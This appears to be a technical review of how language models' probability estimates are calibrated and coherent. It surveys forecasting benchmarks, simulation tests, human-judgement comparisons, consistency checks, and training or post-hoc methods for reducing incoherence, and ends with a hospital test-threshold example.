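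Comparing models with people is useful as a benchmark, and on the election questions people were much less coherent than GPT-5. The comparison is less useful for explaining the models' answers. Theories of human judgement predict Jev's high total for three labels but not its lower probabilities for unpacked descriptions, and they predict the wrong sign for Qwen's token probabilities. Even where a model's averages match people's, the formula that accounts for the match requires only that answers move toward the middle. A model could give such answers without remembering or imagining any rainy days.

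## How can calibration be tested when there is no answer to check against?

When a claim has no answer to check against, evaluators have to test calibration on claims that events will soon settle, in simulated worlds with known chances, or against other people's opinions. None of these tests measures a model's calibration on the indeterminate claims themselves, and none works for claims that are neither true nor false. Good calibration also would not show that the model is coherent.

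A definition from Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, makes the difficulty plain. Take any set of claims, and let *y* be 1 for each true claim and 0 for each false one. The probabilities *p* are calibrated on that set if

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ = *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ

Under a loose definition, a model is calibrated if its probabilities add up to the number of true claims. The usual definition is stricter, because it applies this test separately to each group of claims with the same probability. Both definitions require the evaluator to know how many claims are true, which nobody knows for unsettled claims.

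### Waiting for events to resolve

Events will settle some claims within weeks or months, so an evaluator can record a model's probabilities now and score them later. ForecastBench does this with questions from prediction markets and regularly published data such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models.

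One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made forecasts for it in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that they worked largely alone, even though teams forecast better than individuals, and that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that copies a well-calibrated price will look well calibrated because the traders were. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. Of these, 442 did worse than the market price they received, and none beat it by more than chance could explain.

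A more recent contest used fresh human forecasts. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points. On ordinary forecasting questions, then, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people.

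These are scores for accuracy, which depends on knowledge as well as calibration. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the two:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate questions with different outcomes, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes split between "yes" and "no".

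Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, applied this formula to forecasts from Claude Opus. For questions that resolved after June 2025, the result was 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. Someone who used the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability for every question would score 0 for reliability, 0 for resolution and 0.215 in total. Opus was fairly well calibrated, but it could barely tell likely events from unlikely ones. It received only the text of each question, whereas strong forecasting systems also search for news.

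Those systems have calibration errors too. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, found that adjusting the bots' probabilities with a fitted curve improved their Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016. The adjustment would not have improved perfectly calibrated forecasts.

Calibration can be much worse on unfamiliar questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open problems in geometry and analysis. The estimates averaged 0.617, but the model resolved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. The estimates were still informative, because resolved problems had higher estimates than unresolved ones in about 71% of comparisons.

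Because a conjecture may stay open for a century, the researchers in that study scored a different claim, that the model would resolve it. This left the model's credence in the conjecture itself untested. Credences about life on Mars or the diet of the first people in America may also go untested, since these questions may never be settled. A good record on questions that resolve within months is evidence of calibration on these claims only if the model handles both kinds alike. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open question how far AI forecasters' success extends even to conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

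Evaluators who don't want to wait for an outcome can use past events, but a model may have read about the outcomes during training, and telling it to ignore them doesn't reliably work.

### Known chances and frequencies

In a simulation, an evaluator can find the probability of a single event by running the same situation many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) did this with Micropolis (an open-source version of SimCity), the strategy game Freeciv, and a model of epidemics. They ran each simulation to a certain point, saved it, and wrote a report on its state for the language models to read. Then they continued from the saved point 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a plane crashed within five years in 30 of the 1,000 continuations, the probability of a crash was 0.03.

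This is very close to the "objective" probability that Freedman and Toni wanted. The evaluator can compare it directly with a model's answer, without waiting or grouping claims together.

All 24 models overestimated rare events in the Micropolis simulation. On 940 questions where the true probability was at most 5%, it averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Part of this gap arises because Lee and colleagues selected these questions for their low true probabilities. The models saw a report instead of the full state of the simulation, so they couldn't always tell which events were rare. Anyone with incomplete information will tend to overestimate probabilities selected this way.

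The missing information can't explain everything. In the epidemic simulation, a standard set of equations that used only the report predicted the course of an epidemic without vaccination better than 17 of the 24 models did. (ProbabilityBench, the set of simulated memos, avoids the problem, because its exact probabilities take account only of what each memo states.)

At least one error from the simulations, badly underestimating how large a number could become, also occurs with real data. Lee and colleagues asked models for a number that the outcome had only a 25% chance of exceeding. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns later exceeded that number 56% of the time. For measles cases in American states between 1928 and 1962, outcomes 20 weeks later exceeded it 82% of the time.

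Outside simulations, the nearest equivalent to a known chance is a frequency in a population. Höltgen gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Doctors who also considered age or family history would have put her in a different group and might have given a different figure. A model that answers 87% would therefore match the frequency in one group, but a different answer could match the frequency in another. Choosing a group is harder still for a claim such as "Mars once had life", because nobody has a population of similar planets with known histories.

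### ProbCOPA and human judgements

Human opinion is available for any claim, including those that will never resolve. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) uses it in ProbCOPA, a set of 210 everyday inferences. One goes from "A drought occurred in the region" to "The crops perished", and another goes from the same premise to "The water became contaminated". Nobody can mark these conclusions true or false, because they don't refer to a particular drought.

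Kamath and colleagues took 105 premises from an older test of common sense, in which the task was to choose the likelier of two effects, and made each effect a separate item. Each of 328 native English speakers rated the likelihood of up to 30 effects on a scale from 0 to 100, and every item received between 25 and 30 ratings. The average ratings were stable: when new groups rated 30 of the items, their averages correlated with the original ones at 0.97 or higher.

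The ratings for an item almost always clustered around one value, which suggests that people understood the items the same way. They agreed most about conclusions that were very likely or very unlikely. They did not closely agree that any item was moderately likely.

Eight models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rated every item 30 times. Their typical ratings were close to people's at both ends of the scale, but they rarely gave ratings in the middle. GPT-5 did so a little more often than the others. The models' ratings also varied much less than people's, and Gemini 3's varied less on all 210 items. Raising the temperature didn't solve this, because models often began to produce endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's. More reasoning made no significant difference to the typical rating on any of the 30 items where Kamath and colleagues tried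 it. Pooling all the models' ratings brought them closer to people's, but a second group of people came closer still.

The difference in variation is hard to interpret because the human ratings come from 25 to 30 people with different experiences of droughts and traffic, while a model's 30 ratings come from one system answering the same question repeatedly. One person asked 30 times might also give nearly the same rating each time. A well-informed forecaster who always answered 70 would show no variation and could still be perfectly calibrated.

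Kamath and colleagues connect the models' preference for extreme ratings with earlier findings of overconfidence. This connection may be right, but ProbCOPA can't establish it. If people say that crops perish in 60% of droughts and a model says 90%, the true figure could be 60%, 90% or something else. Costello and Watts argued that random errors pull estimates towards the middle of the scale, so people's ratings might be too moderate.

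A model that matched most people's answers to the Linda problem would violate monotonicity, so agreement with people can require incoherence. ProbCOPA is a good measure of how closely models reproduce human judgement, which matters for some uses, such as predicting how readers will interpret a sentence, but it does not measure calibration to the truth.

### Claims with no truth value

Each of these substitutes fails when a claim is neither true nor false. If a man with slightly thinning hair is a borderline case of "bald", no later event will reveal whether he was bald, and rerunning the world 1,000 times would produce the same borderline case each time.

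Suppose an evaluator finds that 50% of English speakers would call a man bald when he is a borderline case. A model that answers 0.5 would match this figure, but the figure is the probability of a different claim, "a randomly chosen speaker would call him bald", which has an ordinary truth value. On Field's theory, the right credence in "he is bald" is close to 0 whatever share of speakers would call him bald.

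Changing the definition of calibration doesn't help either. Höltgen's equation requires every *y* to be 0 or 1. If we changed it to count borderline claims as ½, a model that gave 0.5 to each would be calibrated. If we counted them as 0, as Field's theory suggests, the same model would be badly miscalibrated. The result depends on the theory of vagueness that the evaluator chose beforehand, as it did with the payment rules for bets.

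### The constant predictor

Perfect calibration would guarantee little even if evaluators had all the answers. A forecaster who gives the same probability of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated, and Matta and colleagues point out that a model can be too, if it always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence.

The study of open problems shows how misleading this can be. If the model had given every problem a probability of 9/87, or about 0.103, it would have been perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score would have been 0.093 instead of 0.351. But identical estimates could not have separated promising problems from hopeless ones, which its actual estimates did to a useful extent.

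A constant predictor is also incoherent unless the constant is 0.5. If it gives 0.103 to both "the model will resolve this problem" and "the model won't", the two probabilities sum to about 0.21 instead of 1.

Matta and colleagues add that a model can be calibrated on a whole dataset and miscalibrated on part of it. For example, a model that is right about 90% of history questions and 10% of chemistry questions could give every answer a probability of 0.5. It would be calibrated on an equal mixture of the two but far off in each subject. Matta and colleagues instead use the questions the model got wrong as their illustration, which proves little because any forecaster who gave those answers a probability above 0 would look overconfident on them.

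### Calibration and coherence in the same model

Matta and colleagues measured both properties in Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model. They compared three measures of its confidence in its own answers: the number it stated, its token probability for "True" as against "False", and the share of 16 replies that agreed with the answer. They tested calibration on 1,500 factual questions and coherence with three rules:

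- Normalization: the model's confidence in all the different answers to one question should sum to 1. This is additivity applied to a partition.
- Conjunction: for a question with two steps, confidence in the final answer should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second step given the first.
- Entailment: confidence in the answer to a two-step question should be no higher than confidence in the second step alone, once the model has the correct answer to the first. This is meant as a test of monotonicity.

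Calibration error was measured by sorting the answers into 20 ranges of confidence, comparing the average confidence in each range with the share of right answers, and taking the root mean square of the differences. Discrimination is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

| | Stated number | "True" against "False" | Agreement of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
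| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Discrimination | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |
| Average miss, normalization | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average miss, conjunction | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |

The stated numbers and token probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and mostly close to 1 even when the answer was wrong. Such extreme values make some of the rules easy to satisfy. A model that gives a confidence of 1 to everything satisfies conjunction, because 1 × 1 = 1, and entailment, because no confidence exceeds another. Matta and colleagues attribute the low miss of 0.060 for conjunction and the low entailment violation rate of 4.9% to near-certainty instead of coherence.

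Normalization tests whether a model's confidences in competing answers sum to 1. If 16 replies contain six different answers and the model is almost certain of each, its confidences sum to about 6 instead of 1. Confidence measured by agreement among the replies always passes this test, because the shares of replies giving each answer must sum to 1.

The agreement measure was much better calibrated, but it broke the entailment rule on 31% of questions. Matta and colleagues conclude that the model itself is incoherent and that the other two measures fail to reveal this.

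The figure of 31% probably overstates the incoherence, because the rule doesn't always follow from the axioms. For example, someone asked "In which country was the author of *Middlemarch* born?" might think the author is equally likely to be George Eliot or Jane Austen, be certain that Austen was born in England, and be 60% sure that Eliot was. Their credence in "England" should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and it should fall to 0.6 if they learn that the author is Eliot. They fail the test even though they are coherent. They would also fail the conjunction test, which requires a credence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 because it ignores the chance of reaching the right country through the wrong author.

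Sampling error can also sometimes put the harder question ahead. If a model gives its favourite answer 70% of the time, that answer's share in a sample of 16 replies has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Matta and colleagues also acknowledge that the share of replies may not be the model's credence. The strongest evidence of incoherence in their results is that the stated numbers and token probabilities fail normalization. At most one of several conflicting answers can be right, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1.

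### Nine other models

Matta and colleagues repeated the tests on nine more models with smaller samples, although some of the results are missing. The five models with entailment results broke the rule on 14% to 40% of questions. Llama 3 8B was the best calibrated of the five by agreement and had the highest violation rate. The standard errors imply that each violation rate comes from only about 14 to 40 questions, so the differences between models mean little.

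On calibration alone, Llama 3.2 3B would rank first among all the models, because its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.000. It got no answers right, and its stated confidence missed normalization by exactly 1.000 on every question. Together, these figures imply that it always stated a confidence of 0.

Larger models weren't consistently more coherent. Matta and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence stayed the same when they paraphrased a question. As Llama models grew from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the average change in agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.63. (One passage in the paper says that smaller models are more sensitive to wording, but the full results show the reverse for this family.)

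The paper compares a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to a version with extra reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but discrimination fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance, and the average error on conjunction grew by 15%. So calibration improved while the confidences became less informative and less consistent. The comparison may not be clean, because the paper names the original model as Llama 3.1 but its figures for that model match those listed elsewhere for Llama 3.3.

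Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step had a better effect. In tests by Matta and colleagues, its calibration error fell from 0.271 to 0.212 and its average miss on conjunction from 0.244 to 0.144, while its sensitivity to paraphrase hardly changed. The 41% drop on conjunction is substantial, although their abstract states that common ways of improving calibration leave violations of the rules unchanged. A fairer reading is that calibration and coherence don't always improve together, so an evaluator has to measure both.

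Matta and colleagues needed known answers to measure calibration and discrimination, and all of these questions had them. Normalization needs no answers, so an evaluator could also test it on claims about life on Mars. The calibration figures don't carry over to unsettled claims, because a model that is well calibrated about trivia may be poorly calibrated about them. Agreement was the best calibrated of the three measures here, but it works poorly for such claims.

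### When calibration does require coherence

Höltgen's definition allows any set of claims, and for some sets we know how many are true without knowing which. If a claim has a truth value, exactly one of the claim and its negation is true, so a model is calibrated on that pair only if its two probabilities sum to 1. Complementarity is therefore calibration on such a pair, just as additivity over a partition is calibration on the partition.

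Monotonicity works the same way. If E implies F, then "E" and "not F" can't both be true, so a model whose probabilities for them sum to more than 1 is certainly miscalibrated on that pair.

A model can be calibrated on a benchmark without being coherent, because benchmarks seldom include both a claim and its negation. If a benchmark included both for every claim, a calibrated model's probabilities for each pair would have to sum to 1 on average, but one pair could still sum to 1.3 and another to 0.7. Requiring calibration on every possible set of claims would be too strict, since on a set with a single claim only probabilities of 0 and 1 could pass.

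An evaluator can use this to find part of a model's calibration error on unsettled claims. Suppose a model rates 100 such claims and their 100 negations, and the 200 probabilities sum to 115. Exactly 100 of the statements are true, so the probabilities are too high by 0.075 on average, whichever 100 are true. The test of Jev with three labels found that model's bias in the same way. A model that answers 0.5 to everything would show no error. For borderline claims, only pairs that sum to more than 1 would count as errors.

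## Why are models incoherent, and what makes them less so?

Models learn to predict text one token at a time, and nothing in that training directly compares a model's answers to different questions. This probably explains much of their incoherence, but the support for this explanation is mostly theoretical. Researchers have tested the remedies more directly. Adjusting a model's answers afterwards, or penalising incoherence during training, can nearly eliminate violations of a chosen coherence rule. The improvement doesn't always extend to other rules, and a model can also reduce violations by giving uninformative answers.

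### What next-token training leaves out

Richardson and colleagues use an example to show how little a model learns directly from a training sentence. From "When driving, it is not safe to drink alcohol", the model learns to expect "alcohol" after the words that precede it. It has to learn from other text that "alcohol" should be unlikely after "When driving, it is safe to drink".

To measure how well models do so, Richardson and colleagues write such connections as logical constraints. They treat "'dog' is a good continuation of 'A golden retriever is a'" as an event that is true or false, and estimate its probability from the model's token probabilities, adjusted for the number of plausible next tokens. The negation constraint is that "dog" should fit after "is a" or after "is not a", but not both. If the two events are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q*, exactly one is true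 with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*. A model passes if this exceeds 0.5, the value when *p* = *q* = 0.5.

This test is easier to pass than complementarity. Probabilities of 0.9 for a claim and 0.4 for its negation violate complementarity because they sum to 1.3, but they pass this test with a score of 0.58. Even so, the 12 models passed on only 16% to 23% of the negation examples.

Two other constraints concern implication. One is that if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal. The other, transitivity, adds the premise that every dog is a mammal. These are the pass rates for the smallest and largest model in each family:

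| Models | Implication | Transitivity | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million to 12 billion parameters | 79.7% → 45.2% | 81.0% → 40.4% | 18.5% → 19.2% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion to 8 billion | 68.7% → 50.0% | 52.7% → 35.2% | 23.1% → 22.7% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 82.8% → 64.1% | 76.4% → 56.4% | 17.2% → 20.9% |

Larger models did worse on implication and transitivity, and models of every size did poorly on negation. Larger models did worse on implication because they increasingly favoured the specific word over the general one. In the smallest Gemma model, the general word's probability was on average 17 points higher than the specific word's, and in the largest it was 24 points lower.

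This violates monotonicity if read as a set of credences about golden retrievers, but it may well be right as a prediction of text, because people probably write "a golden retriever is a dog" more often than "a golden retriever is a mammal". "Dog" and "mammal" also compete for the same place in the sentence. The results therefore show that better text prediction can make token probabilities less coherent, not that larger models have less coherent beliefs. Richardson and colleagues also warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

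### One claim in two styles

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that even a perfect predictor of text can be incoherent. Suppose two authors write equal amounts of the training text. One always asserts a certain claim and writes 80% of the formal passages. The other always denies it and writes 80% of the informal ones. A perfect predictor then gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in formal text and 0.2 in informal text. A bettor could buy a bet on the claim for 0.20 in informal text, sell the same bet for 0.80 in formal text, and gain 0.60 whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the predictions are already perfect.

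A next-token predictor is correct to treat style as evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but argues that a user's choice of formal language is no evidence about the claim. A model that answers users should give the same probability whether the wording is formal or informal, but next-token training doesn't reward this.

The proof explains disagreement between styles better than it explains failures of complementarity, because the perfect predictor's probabilities for a claim and its negation still sum to 1 within any one style. They could sum to more than 1 if each wording resembled text by people who agree with it, but this is conjecture. It also can't explain why Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to only 0.74.

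Dragonevskiy also asked four open models the same questions in two formats, Russian with yes/no answers and English with true/false answers. The average guaranteed profit from betting on one format against the other ranged from 0.021 to 0.151 per unit staked. This fits the proof but doesn't test it, because Dragonevskiy didn't vary the training text. The models were also incoherent within a single format, with a median profit of up to 0.47 on claims and their negations, so they were far from perfect predictors.

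The largest of the four, Qwen2.5-7B, was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median violation was 0.43 for comparisons of mountains and 0.48 for rivers. Dragonevskiy attributes this to the model's uncertainty about heights and lengths. Cho and Koshiyama's models similarly became incoherent only when they had to estimate a probability themselves. If uncertainty makes models incoherent, tests on well-known facts will underestimate how incoherent they are about unsettled claims.

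### Training on facts can reduce coherence

There is direct experimental evidence that training a model on factual questions can make it less coherent. Dragonevskiy gave Qwen2.5-1.5B extra training on yes/no questions about facts, in ten separate runs. Accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 83%, but the average violation of transitivity also rose, from 0.0036 to 0.020. The experiment compared the same model before and after training, so the change can be attributed to the training. But both violations are small, and the result comes from one small model.

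Nobody knows what caused the incoherence. Training that scores each answer separately can raise the probability of one claim without adjusting the probabilities of related claims, but the experiment didn't isolate this mechanism.

### Repairing answers requires a choice

Models are much more coherent when related questions are asked together, but users often ask such questions separately. Step-by-step prompts and argumentation made little consistent difference to coherence in Freedman and Toni's tests. A program can instead collect the answers and adjust them until they are coherent.

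Suppose a model gives three alternatives, exactly one of which is true, probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.24. They sum to 1.14. The program could subtract a third of the excess from each or divide each by 1.14:

| | Original | Equal subtraction | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alternative | 0.50 | 0.453 | 0.439 |
| Second alternative | 0.40 | 0.353 | 0.351 |
| Third alternative | 0.24 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
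| Brier score if the first is true | 0.468 | 0.461 | 0.483 |
| Brier score if the second is true | 0.668 | 0.661 | 0.658 |
| Brier score if the third is true | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.939 |

Equal subtraction gives the coherent probabilities with the smallest straight-line distance from the original numbers, and rescaling gives those with the smallest KL divergence from them. Equal subtraction improves the Brier score by 0.0065 whichever alternative is true, as the accuracy argument for coherence would lead us to expect. Rescaling improves the score by more if the second or third alternative is true but makes it worse if the first is.

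Rescaling has the advantages of preserving the ratios between the probabilities and never making one negative. If the original numbers were 0.90, 0.25 and 0.02, subtracting the same amount from each would take the third below 0. The program would then have to set it to 0, treating that alternative as impossible even though the model gave it a 2% chance.

Neither method identifies which answer was wrong. If only the third answer was wrong, the best repair might be to change it to 0.10 and leave the first two alone. Both methods also assume that one alternative is true. If a model's credences were 0.4 that Sam is rich and 0.4 that he is not, either method would raise both to 0.5, removing the 0.2 that Field reserves for borderline cases.

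A better Brier score doesn't guarantee more correct verdicts. Suppose a model gives a true claim 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another. Averaging them gives 0.45 for both, which reduces the total squared error from 0.625 to 0.605 but leaves neither answer on the right side of 0.5. Dragonevskiy applied such repairs to an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers about 412 claims. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% when the repair reconciled claims with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% when it made two paraphrases of a claim agree.

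### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built repairs of this kind into a forecasting program, ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, writes related ones, asks a model about each separately, and adjusts the probabilities until they are consistent by the logarithmic betting rule. It then returns the adjusted probability for the original question.

One round of correction isn't always enough, because the program writes a new set of related questions each time. Suppose a model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. ArbitrageForecaster would change the first answer to about 0.55 and the second to about 0.65, so they would still differ. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the program to its own output up to four times. For the expected evidence rule, they made up to four successive corrections with different related questions.

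These results are from four rounds with GPT-4o mini answering questions written from news articles. The unmodified model's guaranteed profit averaged 0.030 over all ten checks, and its Brier score was 0.185.

| Rule used for the repair | Failures of that rule | Average profit, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
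| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repairing negation made the forecasts less accurate and less coherent overall. For example, failures of the "and" check rose from 20% to 65%. Repairing expected evidence had the smallest effect on its own failure rate but lowered average profit on all ten checks.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. The experiment as a whole supports this, but the expected evidence version is worth testing on a larger scale. It combines a forecast with the model's answers about other relevant events, so it may use more of the model's information than comparing the forecast with its negation.

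Cost limits this approach. One round using all ten checks would require 49 requests to a model per question, and four rounds would require about 5.8 million. Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds would cost $2,500 per question, even with the inexpensive GPT-4o mini.

### Leaving the inference to a program

A program can also calculate the probabilities in the first place, as Freedman and Toni recommended. In 2023, Lionel Wong and colleagues proposed having a language model translate a description of a situation into a probabilistic program, which is code that specifies how likely the possible events are and how they depend on one another. Separate software then uses the program to answer questions.

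For example, a model might write a program in which rain has a probability of 0.3, and strong wind has a probability of 0.5 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't. The software would calculate 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29 for strong wind, 0.71 for no strong wind, and 0.15 for both rain and strong wind. Exact answers from one program are always coherent, because they come from a single probability distribution.

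The three starting numbers still come from the language model, and they may be poor. The model might also write a different program in another conversation, so the system has to save the first one and reuse it. Even then, the coherence comes from the software, as it does when an argumentative language model reuses an argument tree. A program can also translate the problem badly and still give perfectly coherent probabilities, as one about life on Mars would if it omitted the planet's early climate.

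### A betting penalty in training

Andrews proposes adding the largest guaranteed profit to the training loss. The trainer generates a set of related events, asks the model for their probabilities, calculates the profit with the linear program, and adjusts the model to lower it.

The bettor's stakes determine the direction of the adjustment. In the earlier weather example, the bettor bought a third of a bet on rain and sold a third of a bet on each kind of rain. Raising the model's probability for rain by 0.03 would reduce the profit by 0.01, as would lowering its probability for either kind by 0.03. Training would therefore raise the probability for rain and lower the other two at equal rates. The method doesn't require knowing whether it rains, so it can be used on unsettled claims.

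Andrews offers the penalty as a supplement to other training and reports no experiments. Richardson and colleagues give a reason why logical penalties might not replace next-token training. Of the 2ⁿ ways *n* token predictions could be true or false, only one makes them all true. A negation constraint allows two of four combinations, and an implication allows three of four, so each provides much less information than next-token training does.

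Dragonevskiy tested a simpler betting penalty on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The penalty was half the amount by which the sum of the model's probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from 1, plus half the difference between its answers in two formats. One group of runs combined the penalty with training on facts, and a control group used the same facts without the penalty.

In the first experiment, the penalty reduced the median profit on negation to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the control. But in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse: giving every claim a probability of 0.5, and giving extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but didn't match the facts.

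A second experiment added an "anchor", a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth was known. The results are averages over ten runs:

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts, penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, median profit | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Two formats, average profit | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity, average profit | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

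Eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. The anchor caused some of the improvement on negation, since using it without the betting penalty reduced the median profit to 0.118. The anchor didn't improve agreement between formats, so that gain came from the penalty.

Transitivity improved in all ten runs, even though the training included no transitivity questions. Not every rule improved. In the first experiment, training with the penalty left the average violation for conjunctions almost unchanged (0.070 before, 0.069 after), while training on facts alone raised it to 0.118.

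The effect also extended beyond the phrases used in training. Dragonevskiy trained Phi-3.5-mini in the same way and tested it on a new Russian expression for "it is false that". The median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the control. Results were less stable in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy on facts fell to 51% in one of four runs. Four further runs with a weaker penalty or a stronger anchor avoided this drop, but they are too few to show how well the method works in larger models.

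### Training for stable answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models on a different rule, under which a coherent person's credence today equals the average of the credences they expect to have later. Someone whose credence is 0.6 but who is sure it will be 0.8 tomorrow should raise it to 0.8 now.

Kim and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write a list of answers to a single multiple-choice question, with its earlier answers in its context, and recorded its probabilities for the options at each step. The average probabilities should have stayed the same throughout, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling.

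Kim and colleagues then trained Llama and OLMo 3 7B to make the probabilities for an early answer match those for answers a few steps later. They trained on one set of commonsense questions and tested on new questions from that set, on science questions, and on a general knowledge test. Drift fell substantially on all three, so the gain extended to new subjects. They didn't test whether the training also improved complementarity or additivity.

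Better stability did not reliably improve calibration. With five sampled answers in the prompt, these were the calibration errors before and after training:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 0.197 → 0.067 | 0.236 → 0.159 |
| Science questions | 0.126 → 0.085 | 0.148 → 0.192 |
| General knowledge | 0.128 → 0.157 | 0.151 → 0.299 |

Calibration improved in both models on the kind of question used in training, but in only one of the four other comparisons.

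Andrews cites two experiments in which models became more coherent without a betting penalty. Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson found in 2023 that self-training, in which a model learns from its own output, made models trained on artificial text more coherent. In 2025, Nikhil Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. The model then violated Paleka and colleagues' checks less, although the training didn't target consistency. This contrasts with Dragonevskiy's finding that training on facts increased incoherence. Perhaps training on forecasting outcomes discourages false certainty and training on settled facts doesn't, but neither experiment tests this.

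### Empty and dogmatic answers

A coherence penalty is the same for well-supported probabilities as for any other coherent ones, such as a set that gives every alternative an equal share or always puts all the probability on the first. Kim and colleagues' rule has the same weakness, because a model that is certain of one answer never drifts.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency might learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest having a second model look for checks that the first will fail. Dragonevskiy tried something similar, training a small network to choose bets from a mixture of profitable sets and decoys. The share of its stakes on profitable sets rose from about 50% to 75%. An adversarial model like this can find inconsistencies that the trainer didn't anticipate, but it can't find profitable bets against a model that is coherent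 but dogmatic.

Dogmatism may already make some models look better than they are. Dragonevskiy's original measurements gave Qwen2.5-7B a median incoherence of almost 0, but most of its probabilities were also close to 0 or 1. To reveal this, Dragonevskiy added a measure of how far each answer was from complete uncertainty:

informativeness = 1 − H(*p*)/H(0.5)

H is the entropy of a yes/no probability *p*. Informativeness is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and 1 when *p* is 0 or 1. High informativeness is appropriate for well-known facts but a warning sign on unsettled claims.

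An anchor guards against both kinds of collapse, but it requires claims with known answers. Dragonevskiy left claims about fictional characters and objects unanchored, reasoning that 0.5 was the honest answer for them. That reasoning doesn't apply to claims about life on Mars, where the evidence may support a different number. Training on outcomes can anchor claims that will resolve soon. For claims that may never resolve, trainers have to rely on what the model learns from other claims. None of these experiments tested whether that keeps the model's answers informative.

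## What does incoherence mean for systems that act on a model's probabilities?

Incoherence matters to a decision system when a model's answers to related questions would lead the system to take different actions. The system can then make a bad choice only because of how it worded its question, even if nobody is trying to exploit it. In recent experiments, the strongest models mostly act in line with the probabilities they state, but a system that relies on those probabilities can still go wrong when they conflict.

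### A test ordered at 0.20

Suppose a hospital's program orders a further test whenever the probability that a patient has a disease exceeds 0.20. The program prompts a language model for the probability that the disease is present, gets 0.15, and doesn't order the test. If it had prompted for the probability that the disease is absent, it would have got 0.70. That implies a probability of 0.30 that the disease is present, so the program would have ordered the test.

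The threshold of 0.20 comes from the losses assigned to the two kinds of error. Suppose that testing a healthy patient has a loss of 100, failing to test a sick one has a loss of 400, and the other two outcomes have no loss. If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected loss is 100(1 − *p*) with the test and 400*p* without it, and these are equal when *p* is 0.2. In general, if the loss from a miss is *r* times the loss from a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(*r* + 1). *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) used this rule to set thresholds in an experiment on screening for kidney disease.

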